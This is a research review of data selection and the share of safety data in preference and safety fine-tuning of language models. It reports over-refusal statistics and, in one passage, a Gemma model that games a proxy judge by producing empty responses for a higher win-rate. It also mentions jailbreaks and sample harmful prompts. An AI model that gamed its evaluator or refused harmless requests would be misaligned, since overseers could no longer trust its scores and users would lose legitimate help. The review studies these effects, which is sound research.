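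Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, offer an explanation that does cover losses to random sampling. They tested the rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which favours pairs with a wide margin between the model's scores. It worked well on a Gemma model but did worse than random sampling on Llama-2, especially in later rounds. Early in training, a wide margin often marks a pair that the model ranks wrongly, and a label corrects it. As the model improves, most wide margins mark pairs that it already ranks correctly. Under the DPO loss, a label that confirms a 3-point margin has about a tenth of the effect of a label on an evenly matched pair, so the rule ends up selecting mostly pairs whose labels barely change the model.

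Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random sampling, with each round of choosing pairs and updating the model taking 181 seconds instead of 9. In these trials the extra time usually saved no labels, though three more minutes on one processor might be worthwhile if they saved an hour of human labelling.

### When a higher win-rate means a broken model

The large apparent wins for active selection in the last two rows of the table come from runs in which some of the models trained on randomly sampled data collapsed, meaning they lost much of their general ability.

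With Beaver as judge, the three Gemma-2B runs that used random sampling lost 9.6 points of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Those figures would fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing. The runs that used active selection had no such loss. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile training more stable. This is plausible, but the evidence in this setting may amount to one collapse in three random runs and none in three active runs.

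The protection was also unreliable. On UltraFeedback, models trained with active selection lost more than nine points on average in three of the nine combinations, including one where random sampling caused no damage. Across all 27 combinations, losses that large occurred six times with random sampling and three times with active selection.

One run shows how badly a win-rate can mislead. Oh and colleagues tracked Gemma-2B on 16 prompts as it trained with Beaver as judge:

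| Training step | Average length of response (characters) | Empty responses | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

By the end the model wrote nothing at all, and its win-rate was higher than ever. The judge here is only a proxy for human preferences, and it evidently gave an empty response a better score than most of the original ones. Training then pushed the model towards whatever the judge scored highly. (Oh and colleagues don't say whether this run used random or active selection.)

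An unsafe-response rate would not have exposed the problem either, but a test of false refusals would have exposed it at once.

The weak DeBERTa judge led to a different kind of failure. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with it replied with a remark about a rigged election. Win-rates with this judge often exceeded 90%.

### Large gains from contrasting responses

The best evidence against Oh and colleagues comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For every prompt, they collected answers from 30 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and compared rules for choosing which two answers to label, rather than which prompts to use.

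Their active rules rely on a reward model that gives each answer a score and a margin of error. The model consists of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the margin of error comes from the spread of the networks' scores. After each batch of 64 prompts, the reward model trains on the new labels.

Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules for choosing pairs of answers. DRTS draws a random score for each answer from within its margin of error and picks the highest-scoring answer, then draws again and picks the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest score gap possible within the margins of error. Both rules are designed to pair a good answer with a bad one, with some allowance for answers whose quality is still uncertain.

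A large language model then labelled the chosen pairs, and the team used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average gain on four tests, in percentage points. Three of the tests cover mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions, and the fourth is AlpacaEval 2, which is scored as a win rate. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that use different loss functions. The last column gives the gain on a standard test when the team used the same pairs to train a reward model instead.

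| How the rule picks two answers | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 | +29.7 |
| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | +2.3 | +12.8 | +10.3 | +22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 | +31.2 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 | +33.9 |
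| A 32-billion-parameter model against a 0.6-billion one (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 | +10.0 |

With DPO, DRTS gained about 8 points more than random sampling. It also beat random sampling by 4.7 to 6.8 points on three other collections of prompts. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by the new rules produced a better model than training on 60,000 random ones.

The headline figures are somewhat too favourable to targeted selection. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1. They also tuned some settings for each active rule using its results after training, and random sampling has no equivalent tuning. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of DRTS's lead over random sampling. Even allowing for all of this, a lead of several points remains.

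The size of the lead depends heavily on the training algorithm. With SimPO, DRTS beat random sampling by only 1.5 points, and repeated SimPO runs typically differed by that much. Switching from DPO to SimPO while keeping random pairs added 12 points, more than any selection rule added under DPO. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to try another algorithm before a more sophisticated selection rule.

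Uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB. InfoMax selects for uncertainty alone, and it did worse than random sampling with all three algorithms. DeltaQwen had the best result with DPO, yet it uses no uncertainty estimates and no labels. It assumes that the larger model's answer is better, an idea also used in developing Olmo 3.

The successful rules all choose pairs with a wide gap in quality. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, the better and worse answers averaged 4.5 and 3.6 in random pairs, and 4.8 and 2.0 in DRTS pairs. In DTS pairs they averaged 4.9 and 4.6, which leaves the model little to learn from. DeltaQwen always compares the same two models, and its poor reward-model score suggests that a reward model also needs variety.

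### Smaller gains from gradients, near-ties and variety

Lin and colleagues' own rule, ActiveDPO, estimates how much each pair would change the model. For each response, it calculates the gradient of the model's implied score, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that score. It then picks the pair that maximises

$$\big\lVert \nabla r(x,y_1) - \nabla r(x,y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

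The matrix V records the gradients of pairs already chosen. Weighting by its inverse lowers the scores of similar pairs, so the rule favours pairs that differ from them.

In each round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of them. The prompts asked for summaries of Reddit posts or long answers to questions. A reward model supplied the labels and graded the trained models' responses to 100 prompts. ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random sampling and two older active methods on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. Its lead in win-rate was less steady and appeared mainly in the last few rounds. Using the same reward model for labels and grades is also a weakness, since the collapsed Gemma model shows how much a judge's scores can rise without the model getting better.

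Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models. They also found that the best data can depend on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win-rate for one copy and the worst for the other. If this is common, no fixed list of useful pairs will suit every model, so developers have a reason to use the current model to guide selection.

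Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, borrowed a measure from finance. The Sharpe ratio divides an investment's average return by the standard deviation of its returns. Here the "return" is the size of the change a label would make to the model, which depends on which response the annotator prefers. If both outcomes are equally likely, the ratio simplifies to

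$$\frac{1}{\lvert 2\sigma(d) - 1 \rvert}, \quad \text{where } d = \beta\,(g_1 - g_2)$$

The ratio is about 1.3 when the model scores one response 2 points above the other, about 20 when the gap is 0.1, and infinite when the scores are tied. The rule therefore favours pairs that the model scores equally or nearly so, whereas Oh and colleagues selected pairs with wide margins.

Belakaria and colleagues also tried a version that uses the model's own estimate of which response will win. It performed about the same, because both formulas fall steadily as d moves away from zero and so rank every set of pairs in the same order.

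They tested the rule on existing pairs from HH-RLHF and from a collection of Reddit comments, labelling the top sixth of each batch. The models were GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the ones marked as better in the dataset, and was shown each pair in both orders. The gain was modest: at best, the win-rate was 5% higher than with ordinary DPO, which does no selection.

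Selection has a longer record in training reward models. An early example is BAL-PM (2024), a Bayesian method by Carvalho Melo and colleagues that selects pairs a preference model is unsure about, from a wide range of prompts. They included varied prompts because selecting on uncertainty alone kept producing near-duplicates. They reported that BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random sampling.

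Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combined the same two aims in a rule from the classical theory of experimental design. It chooses the set of pairs that maximises

$$\det \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, v_i v_i^{\top}$$

For each pair i, v is the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses, and p is the predicted probability that the first one wins. The determinant is large when the differences point in many directions, so a varied set of pairs scores higher. The factor p(1 − p) gives more weight to pairs whose outcome is uncertain. It is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when the reward model is 99% sure. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which you learn little about either player.

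Shen and colleagues tested two versions of this rule against six alternatives, including random sampling and each half of Muldrew and colleagues' rule. They used three models' responses to the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts in HH-RLHF, and an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. Both versions did better than the alternatives and varied less between runs.

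### Why the trials disagree

The range of responses available matters most, because selection can't find a strong contrast in quality if the pool doesn't contain one. In the trial by Oh and colleagues, a single small model wrote both responses in every pair, so they were probably similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models of very different sizes. When they limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the benefit of DRTS fell substantially, but a pool of just the five largest and five smallest did nearly as well as all 30.

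The word "margin" also has two meanings in these trials. Oh and colleagues selected pairs in which the trained model favoured one response, which often meant that it had nothing left to learn from them. DRTS selects pairs whose responses differ in quality according to a separate reward model, whether or not the trained model has learned the difference. The two rules can therefore pick quite different pairs.

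The number of labels could matter too. ActiveDPO chose 50 pairs at a time, and a few bad choices make up a large part of such a small batch. With thousands of labels, a random sample will usually contain enough useful pairs. Melikidze and colleagues saw this with IPO and SimPO, where random sampling caught up once the dataset was large.

Together, the trials support a narrower version of the claim about average scores. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone adds little to average scores and can lower them, but under DPO, selecting pairs with a wide gap in quality can raise them substantially, even compared with spending the same effort on many more random labels. The gain from wide-gap pairs was found with only one base model and one judge, but it is too large and too consistent across prompts to dismiss.

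### What these trials can say about rare cases

The harmlessness trial by Oh and colleagues tests only whether one active rule chooses better pairs within safety data. It doesn't involve a search for rare prompts. Sensitive requests are common in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, so even the random sample was targeted by topic. Prompts in that part of the dataset ask for a named financier's home address, for ways to paint graffiti without being caught on camera, and for the model to say something harmful.

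The other trials are even less relevant to the question. Lin and colleagues used summaries and general questions, and Melikidze and colleagues labelled one pair for every prompt, so neither team looked for dangerous requests. If their prompts included a few, any improvement on them would not have been visible in the win rate, for the arithmetic reasons given earlier.

None of these five trials reports an unsafe-response rate or a worst-case score for its selection methods. Several come close:

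- Oh and colleagues list harmlessness results separately, but their GPT-5 judges picked one overall winner on six criteria, including clarity and completeness. A well-written harmful answer could win.
- The reward-model test that Melikidze and colleagues used has a safety category. They give safety scores when they compare candidate judges and when they check how much results vary between training runs, but not for the different selection rules. Between runs with different random seeds, the safety score varied about three times as much as the overall score, so a fair comparison of selection rules on safety would need several runs of each.
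- Belakaria and colleagues trained on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF together and report a single win-rate for both.
- Shen and colleagues report harmlessness separately, but their test of the top choice among 500 responses measures the best response a reward model can find. A safety test would look at the worst.

The rules would probably behave very differently on rare failures. If a model confidently prefers a harmful answer to a refusal, a rule that selects near-ties would skip that pair, and the rule of Shen and colleagues would give it little weight unless it was unlike the pairs already chosen. The wide-margin rule could select it. A method that wastes labels on ordinary prompts could therefore still help find dangerous mistakes, but an average score would not show this benefit.

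A pool of answers from many models, including weak and poorly trained ones, could supply harmful responses that the trained model almost never writes itself, but those answers would need a different judge. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used scores truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, but not harmlessness. On a request for a phishing email, a competent email could score near the top and a flat refusal near the bottom. A rule that selects the pair with the widest score gap would then pick those two answers and mark the harmful one as better.

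## Experiments that change the share of safety data

Some experiments vary how much safety data a model receives, which none of the trials of active selection did. Researchers train several copies of a model with different amounts, then measure harmful answers, false refusals and general helpfulness in each copy. Nearly all of this evidence comes from demonstrations, so it bears only indirectly on preference pairs.

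### Llama 2 and the disappearing tail

Meta ran an experiment of this kind in 2023 while developing Llama 2-Chat. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw unsafe answers, then picked the safest of several responses to each. Meta trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus a different fraction of the roughly 100,000 safety examples for each version.

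| Portion of the safety data used | Safety examples (approx.) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

It isn't entirely clear whether Meta trained these versions on preference pairs or demonstrations. Meta describes the data as part of the reinforcement learning stage, which depends on preference pairs, but it cites the training recipe for supervised fine-tuning.

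Meta graded the results with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The average safety score rose as the safety share increased, and the lowest scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

The lowest scores disappeared as safety data was added, which is good evidence that this data helps in rare cases. But the scores came from Meta's own safety reward model, which can give a bad answer a high score for sounding cautious. One test prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained with all the safety data warned the user against sexual activity with a pan and received a safety score of 0.92. The model trained with none described a dish, though the wrong one, and scored 0.53.

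The helpfulness score stayed steady when Meta added safety data without removing anything, which made the largest training set about 11% bigger than the smallest. The experiment doesn't measure how much helpfulness would be lost if a developer with a fixed budget had to give up some ordinary examples to pay for safety ones. With 900,000 ordinary examples, the loss would probably be small.

### False refusals as a second rare case

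Meta also used a classifier to count false refusals. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, these rose with the share of safety data, but only from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one to eight in about 16,000 prompts. Meta then tested 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. On these, the rate rose from 15% to 27%.

Both results can be true of the same model because borderline prompts are rare. Suppose that all eight refusals on ordinary prompts were responses to borderline ones, and that the model refused 27% of those. Then about one ordinary prompt in 540 would be borderline. If each additional refusal turned a tie into a loss, the rise from 15% to 27% would lower the model's win-rate by

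$$0.12 \times \tfrac{1}{540} \times 0.5 \approx 0.0001$$

or about 0.01 percentage points. By the same formula as for dangerous prompts, detecting so small a change would take about 80 million comparisons. Meta needed only 210 prompts because it chose them for the purpose.

Safety training therefore has to get two rare cases right, dangerous requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. Improving a model on one tends to make it worse on the other, and errors on either barely change an average across all prompts. False refusals also probably affect some users more than others. Nurses and security guards probably send far more borderline prompts than most people, so a false refusal rate that looks negligible across all users could still make a model frustrating for them.

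### How far a few hundred demonstrations go

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested much smaller amounts of safety data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general demonstrations plus 100 to 2,000 safety demonstrations. They drew the safety prompts at random from a collection of hired workers' attempts to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 reworded the prompts as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. Because the prompts were chosen at random, the experiment tests only the effect of the amount of safety data.

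Bianchi and colleagues found that without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety demonstrations and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which made up 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results.

Slightly larger shares of safety data did harm. With 2,000 safety demonstrations, or 9% of the training data, LLaMA 7B was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. Yet the model's win-rate against an older OpenAI model was 33.0%, compared with 30.2% before any safety training, a difference that could be due to chance. Its accuracy on a standard reading test was 77.1%, compared with 77.2%. Anyone who relied on these two scores would have concluded that the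 extra safety data did no harm.

These results support the idea that a language model already has some concept of a dangerous request and needs only a few examples to connect it with refusal. A few hundred dangerous prompts may be enough, but developers would need to search for them rather than sample user traffic at random. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to label about 500,000 randomly sampled prompts to find 500 dangerous ones.

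The test was fairly easy because the harmful prompts were direct requests. Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to still find ways round the training. They also suspected the overcaution arose because the training data contained too few harmless prompts like those in XSTest.

### Adding borderline prompts to the mix

Meta addressed that gap in its next generation of models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It included both adversarial and borderline prompts in its fine-tuning demonstrations and in the preference pairs for DPO. The best ratio of the two in the demonstrations depended on model size. Larger models achieved a better trade-off between harmful answers and false refusals, presumably because they could better distinguish the two kinds of prompt. A share of safety data that works for a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one.

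*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), an open project, examines the balance between safety and general data in more detail, though on a tiny scale. The team gave further safety training to a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had already learned from about 291,000 general demonstrations and refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Every training mix contained the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, while the amount of general data varied. All the data were demonstrations. The table gives five of the six mixes.

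| General data as a share of the mix | Harmful requests refused, out of 16 | Harmless requests refused, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

The differences between the bottom three rows mean very little, because there were so few test prompts and only one training run per mix. The fall from 11 false refusals to between two and four is more convincing. The number of refusals in the training data stayed the same, so the model became less cautious because the rest of the data changed.

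An earlier mistake by Menezes and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they greatly increased the number of refusals without adding general data, the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. Adding 1,500 general demonstrations reduced that to 24%, and adding more examples of helpful answers, including answers to people in crisis, reduced it to 12%. On a larger test, the final model refused 97% of 218 harmful requests and 9% of 184 harmless ones.

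Percentages from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on which stages of training are counted. Refusals made up between about a third and three quarters of the data in the second round of training, but only about 0.5% when the general training before it is included. A developer who copied a "10% safety share" from one project to another could end up with a very different amount of safety data.

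### How the wording of a refusal changes the effect

The trade-off also depends on what the safety examples contain. *Refuse without Refusal* compares three kinds of demonstration for the same harmful prompts: a bare refusal, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help; a refusal with an explanation of the danger; and the explanation alone. Kim and Kim, who ran the experiment, combined 1,024 general demonstrations with 256 safety ones, then repeated the training with up to 2,048 safety examples. If the general data stayed the same size, the safety share rose from 20% to 67%, far beyond the range Meta tested.

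The table gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training.

| Safety examples | Bare refusal | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

When the safety data consisted of bare refusals, increasing it eightfold, from 256 to 2,048 examples, reduced by two thirds the share of safe prompts that the model answered. The share of harmful requests it answered fell only from 3% to 1% on one test and from 2% to 0% on another. Once harmful answers are that rare on a test, more refusal examples can hardly improve the score, but they can still make the model more cautious.

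When the extra data contained only explanations, it did little damage to Llama. Results for other models were more mixed. Gemma-2-9B, for example, went from answering 68% of the safe prompts to 60%. Explanations could also lead a model to answer more harmful requests. Mistral-7B answered 12% of the harmful requests on one test with 512 explanation-only examples, compared with 2% with 512 bare refusals.

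(The false refusal rates in this experiment are higher than a looser definition would give. The AI judge counted a response to a safe prompt as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, even if it went on to answer the question.)

Kim and Kim ran several more tests to find out why refusals spread to harmless questions. When they put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation, the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase has nothing to do with danger, so repetition itself seems to be part of the cause. Rotating among 15 wordings of the refusal raised the share from 39% to 55%.

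In another test, they added the refusal only to training examples whose prompts contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% before. Its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that the model had linked the stock refusal with a word, and that more copies of the same example would strengthen the link. (Questions about money were an exception. The model answered fewer of them whichever word the researchers chose.)

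Meta's own chat version of the same Llama model, trained on far more data of every kind, still showed the trade-off. It answered 85% of the safe XSTest prompts, more than any model in the table, but it also answered 7% and 4% of the harmful requests on the two tests, compared with 3% and 2% for the model trained on 256 bare refusals.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a case in which adding safety data did not reduce harmful answers, unlike in the experiments above. They studied what happens when companies or researchers fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular task, such as mathematics or translation. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the task data is harmless. A common remedy is to mix in some safety data, so they added one safety demonstration for every 100 task demonstrations, drawn at random from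 two public safety collections, BeaverTails and Aegis.

The table shows the unsafe-response rate, averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Task data only | With 1% BeaverTails | With 1% Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20% | 59% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 50% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 88% | 38% |

On one task, a set of commonsense puzzles, about 100 random BeaverTails examples raised Llama's unsafe-response rate from 16% to 79%. The same number of Aegis examples lowered it to 2%, even though the share of safety data was the same.

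Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Raising the share of BeaverTails data led to more harmful answers. A small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the narrow range of risks in the sample. False refusals usually rose when harmful answers fell.

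They blame the BeaverTails result on noisy examples. A safety dataset can contain unsafe responses, and the model learns to imitate those too, so increasing the dataset's share adds harmful examples along with useful ones. The formula for dividing a budget between groups doesn't account for this, because it assumes that more examples from a group never raise the error on that group.

They addressed this by selecting examples of what the model lacked. For each harmful prompt, they used the model's internal representations to measure how much the dataset's safe response and the model's own response each resembled a refusal. They kept the examples with the largest gaps between the two. With Llama and BeaverTails, this cut the unsafe-response rate from 59% to 14%.

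That figure overstates the value of the ranking, because the method chose only from harmful prompts with refusals, while the random sample apparently came from the whole collection. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, then sampled evenly across types of harm, reached 28%. So about two thirds of the improvement did not require ranking the data by what the model lacked. Even then, the model was less safe than it would have been without any BeaverTails data.

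On the cleaner Aegis data, the full method beat random sampling by 3 to 9 percentage points, compared with 26 to 46 points on BeaverTails. Careful selection seems to matter most when the safety data is poor. If a developer has already checked that the responses are safe, a random sample of them may provide most of the benefit. Testing this requires experiments that hold the number of safety examples fixed.

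### Preference pairs and models that never refuse

There is much less evidence on preference pairs. Besides the six versions described above, Meta compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one with adversarial prompts in its reinforcement learning and one without. The adversarial prompts reduced the number of responses with the lowest safety scores and left helpfulness scores about the same. This stage used a safety reward model trained on preference pairs, but a comparison of only two versions can't show how much safety data is enough or when it becomes too much.

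The Llama 2-Chat model had also learned to refuse before this stage, from a few thousand safety demonstrations, and that may have been essential. Menezes and colleagues tried three times to use DPO to make a model safer when it complied with nearly all harmful requests, and failed each time. One attempt used about 28,400 ready-made pairs. Another paired refusals with the harmful answers the model had actually given, which is close to ideal targeting.

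By the end of that second attempt, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests and still complied with requests from its training data.

The DPO loss explains how this can happen. It depends only on how far the refusal has gained on the harmful answer since training began, so the refusal never has to become the likelier of the two. Training reached an average margin of 1.03 with β set to 0.1, so the odds of the refusal relative to the harmful answer had typically risen by a factor of

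$$e^{1.03/0.1} \approx 30{,}000$$

If the refusal started out a million times less likely than the harmful answer, it would still be more than 30 times less likely after training. The model would keep complying even though its training statistics looked nearly perfect.

Demonstrations avoid this problem because they directly raise the probability of a refusal, and the same team's safety demonstrations worked. The models and tests were small, however, and larger developers do use DPO for safety, as Meta did with Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning. Doing the supervised fine-tuning first probably matters. If a model almost never refuses, a developer could greatly increase the safety share of its preference pairs, see no change in behaviour, and wrongly conclude that targeted pairs are useless.

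## Experiments that change which safety examples are used

To find out which safety examples are worth collecting, researchers hold the number of examples fixed and vary the dangerous prompts, the responses to them, the labels, or how training uses them. Most of these experiments draw even their random samples from dangerous prompts, so they test only whether more careful selection improves results.

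### Covering more kinds of danger

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tried to pick safety demonstrations that cover as many kinds of danger as possible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into features. Only a few features are active for any one text, and researchers can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Their autoencoder had about 130,000 features, including one for biological weapons and one for punctuation.

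To find the features related to safety, Li and colleagues compared how often each one was active in safety prompts (p) and in ordinary prompts (q):

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A feature counted as safety-related if its score was above zero. The score depends on relative differences, so a rare feature can score highly. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.02% of ordinary ones scores about 4.6. A feature active in 60% of safety prompts and 50% of ordinary ones scores only 0.4, although the gap in percentage points is five times as large.

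They then built the dataset one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{safety features not yet covered}}{\text{number of words}}$$

Once the dataset covers a feature, further prompts add nothing to their score by activating it, so the rule selects prompts about other kinds of danger. Dividing by length stops the rule from favouring long prompts, which activate more features because they contain more words. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked 8th because it touches on legal loopholes, financial misconduct and accountability, while a 212-word prompt that repeated one request to justify violent protests ranked 18,773rd.

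The rule improved coverage. A language model separately marked 11,470 of the features as safety-related, and 1,200 prompts chosen by the rule activated 91.7% of them, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random prompts. The figure for random prompts is also high because every prompt in the pool was dangerous.

Li and colleagues tested the effect on safety by training a version of Llama 3.1 on 1,200 demonstrations from TRIDENT-Core, a public collection of about 26,000. The model could already follow instructions but had no previous safety training. The table shows its unsafe-response rate on two sets of tests, SALAD-Bench and S-Eval. Both contain plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a story.

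| How the 1,200 examples were chosen | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | S-Eval jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench plain requests | S-Eval plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.7% | 24.3% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Fewest features covered | 21.8% | 26.4% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Evenly across clusters of similar prompts | 17.8% | 24.4% | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| Most new features | 11.8% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 9.3% |
| Most new features per word | 10.0% | 17.3% | 2.2% | 6.4% |

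On jailbreaks, the full rule cut unsafe responses by a quarter to a half. The gains on plain requests were much smaller, and coverage probably doesn't explain them, because examples chosen to cover the fewest features also beat random sampling there and came close to the full rule.

### When random sampling catches up

The advantage over random sampling nearly disappeared with stronger training. For the comparison above, Li and colleagues used a very low learning rate, partly to make differences between datasets easy to see. In their main experiments, they used a learning rate ten times higher and 2,400 demonstrations. A model trained on a random sample from TRIDENT-Core then gave unsafe responses to only 2.5% of the SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, a quarter of the best selection rule's rate with weaker training.

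The main experiments also used TRIDENT-Edge, a related collection of about 19,000 demonstrations. Li and colleagues recommend a dataset called Less is Safer, which contains 1,200 safety examples selected from TRIDENT-Edge and 1,200 borderline prompts with helpful answers. The next table shows the results averaged over six measures of unsafe responses and five tests of false refusals.

| Training data | Llama 3.1: unsafe | Llama 3.1: false refusals | Qwen3.5-9B: unsafe | Qwen3.5-9B: false refusals |
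|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,000 of TRIDENT-Edge | 2.0% | 49% | 2.8% | 40% |
| Random 2,400 of TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3% | 52% | 5.1% | 35% |
| Selected 2,400, safety only | 2.1% | 56% | – | – |
| 2,400 borderline only | 27.4% | 18% | – | – |
| Less is Safer (1,200 of each) | 4.4% | 28% | 9.7% | 16% |

Llama trained on a random eighth of TRIDENT-Edge was nearly as safe as Llama trained on the whole collection. It was also safer than Llama trained on Less is Safer on five of the six measures and tied on the sixth. That comparison slightly disadvantages selection, since only half of Less is Safer consists of safety examples. But training on 2,400 selected safety examples instead of 2,400 random ones prevented only about one more unsafe response in 600, and it caused more false refusals.

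Selection therefore seems to help most when there are few safety examples or the training is light. A 2025 study, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, suggests the same. It compared ways of choosing 50 to 1,000 safety demonstrations to mix into other fine-tuning data. The most reliable method took clear refusals from a wide range of harm categories, and its advantage was greatest with small and medium-sized sets.

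The closest equivalent for preference pairs is *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a selection rule that favours a varied set of pairs, like the rule Shen and colleagues used for reward models. Training on 30,000 pairs chosen this way from 259,000 recovered most of the safety gain from the full set. That result alone is weak evidence for the selection rule, because a random eighth of TRIDENT-Edge also recovered nearly all the benefit of the full collection.

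### Trading refusals for borderline prompts

The main advantage of Less is Safer is that it causes far fewer false refusals, mostly because half of its safety examples are borderline prompts. On Llama, replacing half of 2,400 selected safety examples with borderline prompts cut false refusals from 56% to 28%, but raised unsafe responses from 2.1% to 4.4%. Using only borderline prompts left the model answering more than a quarter of harmful requests.

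Li and colleagues used a group of language models to write the borderline prompts. One model rewrites a harmless prompt to sound more dangerous, a second checks whether the new version would set off a safety filter, and a third checks that it is still harmless. If either check fails, the first model tries again. In one case, the first model started with a prompt about writing an angry message to a public figure. Its first rewrite was a question about how to track an official's private schedule, which the third model rejected as stalking. Its second was about how to follow the official's public appearances, and passed. A professional annotator judged 91% of a sample of 200 final prompts suitable.

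The choice of borderline prompts seems to matter too. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the features that a language model had marked as safety-related, unsafe responses on Llama hardly changed, but false refusals rose from 28% to 39% on Llama and only from 16% to 19% on Qwen. Li and colleagues didn't compare their borderline prompts with ordinary harmless ones, which also reduced false refusals in Menezes and colleagues' experiments.

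All of these results come from demonstrations, and the model copied more from them than whether to answer or refuse. About 65% of the demonstrated responses to borderline prompts ended with a phrase like "I hope this helps". The model trained on Less is Safer ended 20% of its safe answers to S-Eval jailbreaks this way, while a model trained only on the safety half never did. The first model had apparently learned to treat a jailbreak like a borderline prompt, by helping with the harmless part and declining the rest.

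### Training on a model's own failures

Another way to choose safety prompts is to find the ones the model gets wrong. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, gave two Llama 3 chat models 5,000 jailbreaks and generated 64 responses to each. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. About half of the jailbreaks never succeeded. Gupta and colleagues kept the roughly 2,400 per model that succeeded sometimes but not always, and paired each with a safe response the model had written itself.

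They then compared training on the hardest half of these prompts with training on a random half. Some runs also included an equal number of borderline prompts that looked like jailbreaks but were harmless. The table shows unsafe responses to new jailbreaks and false refusals on new borderline prompts.

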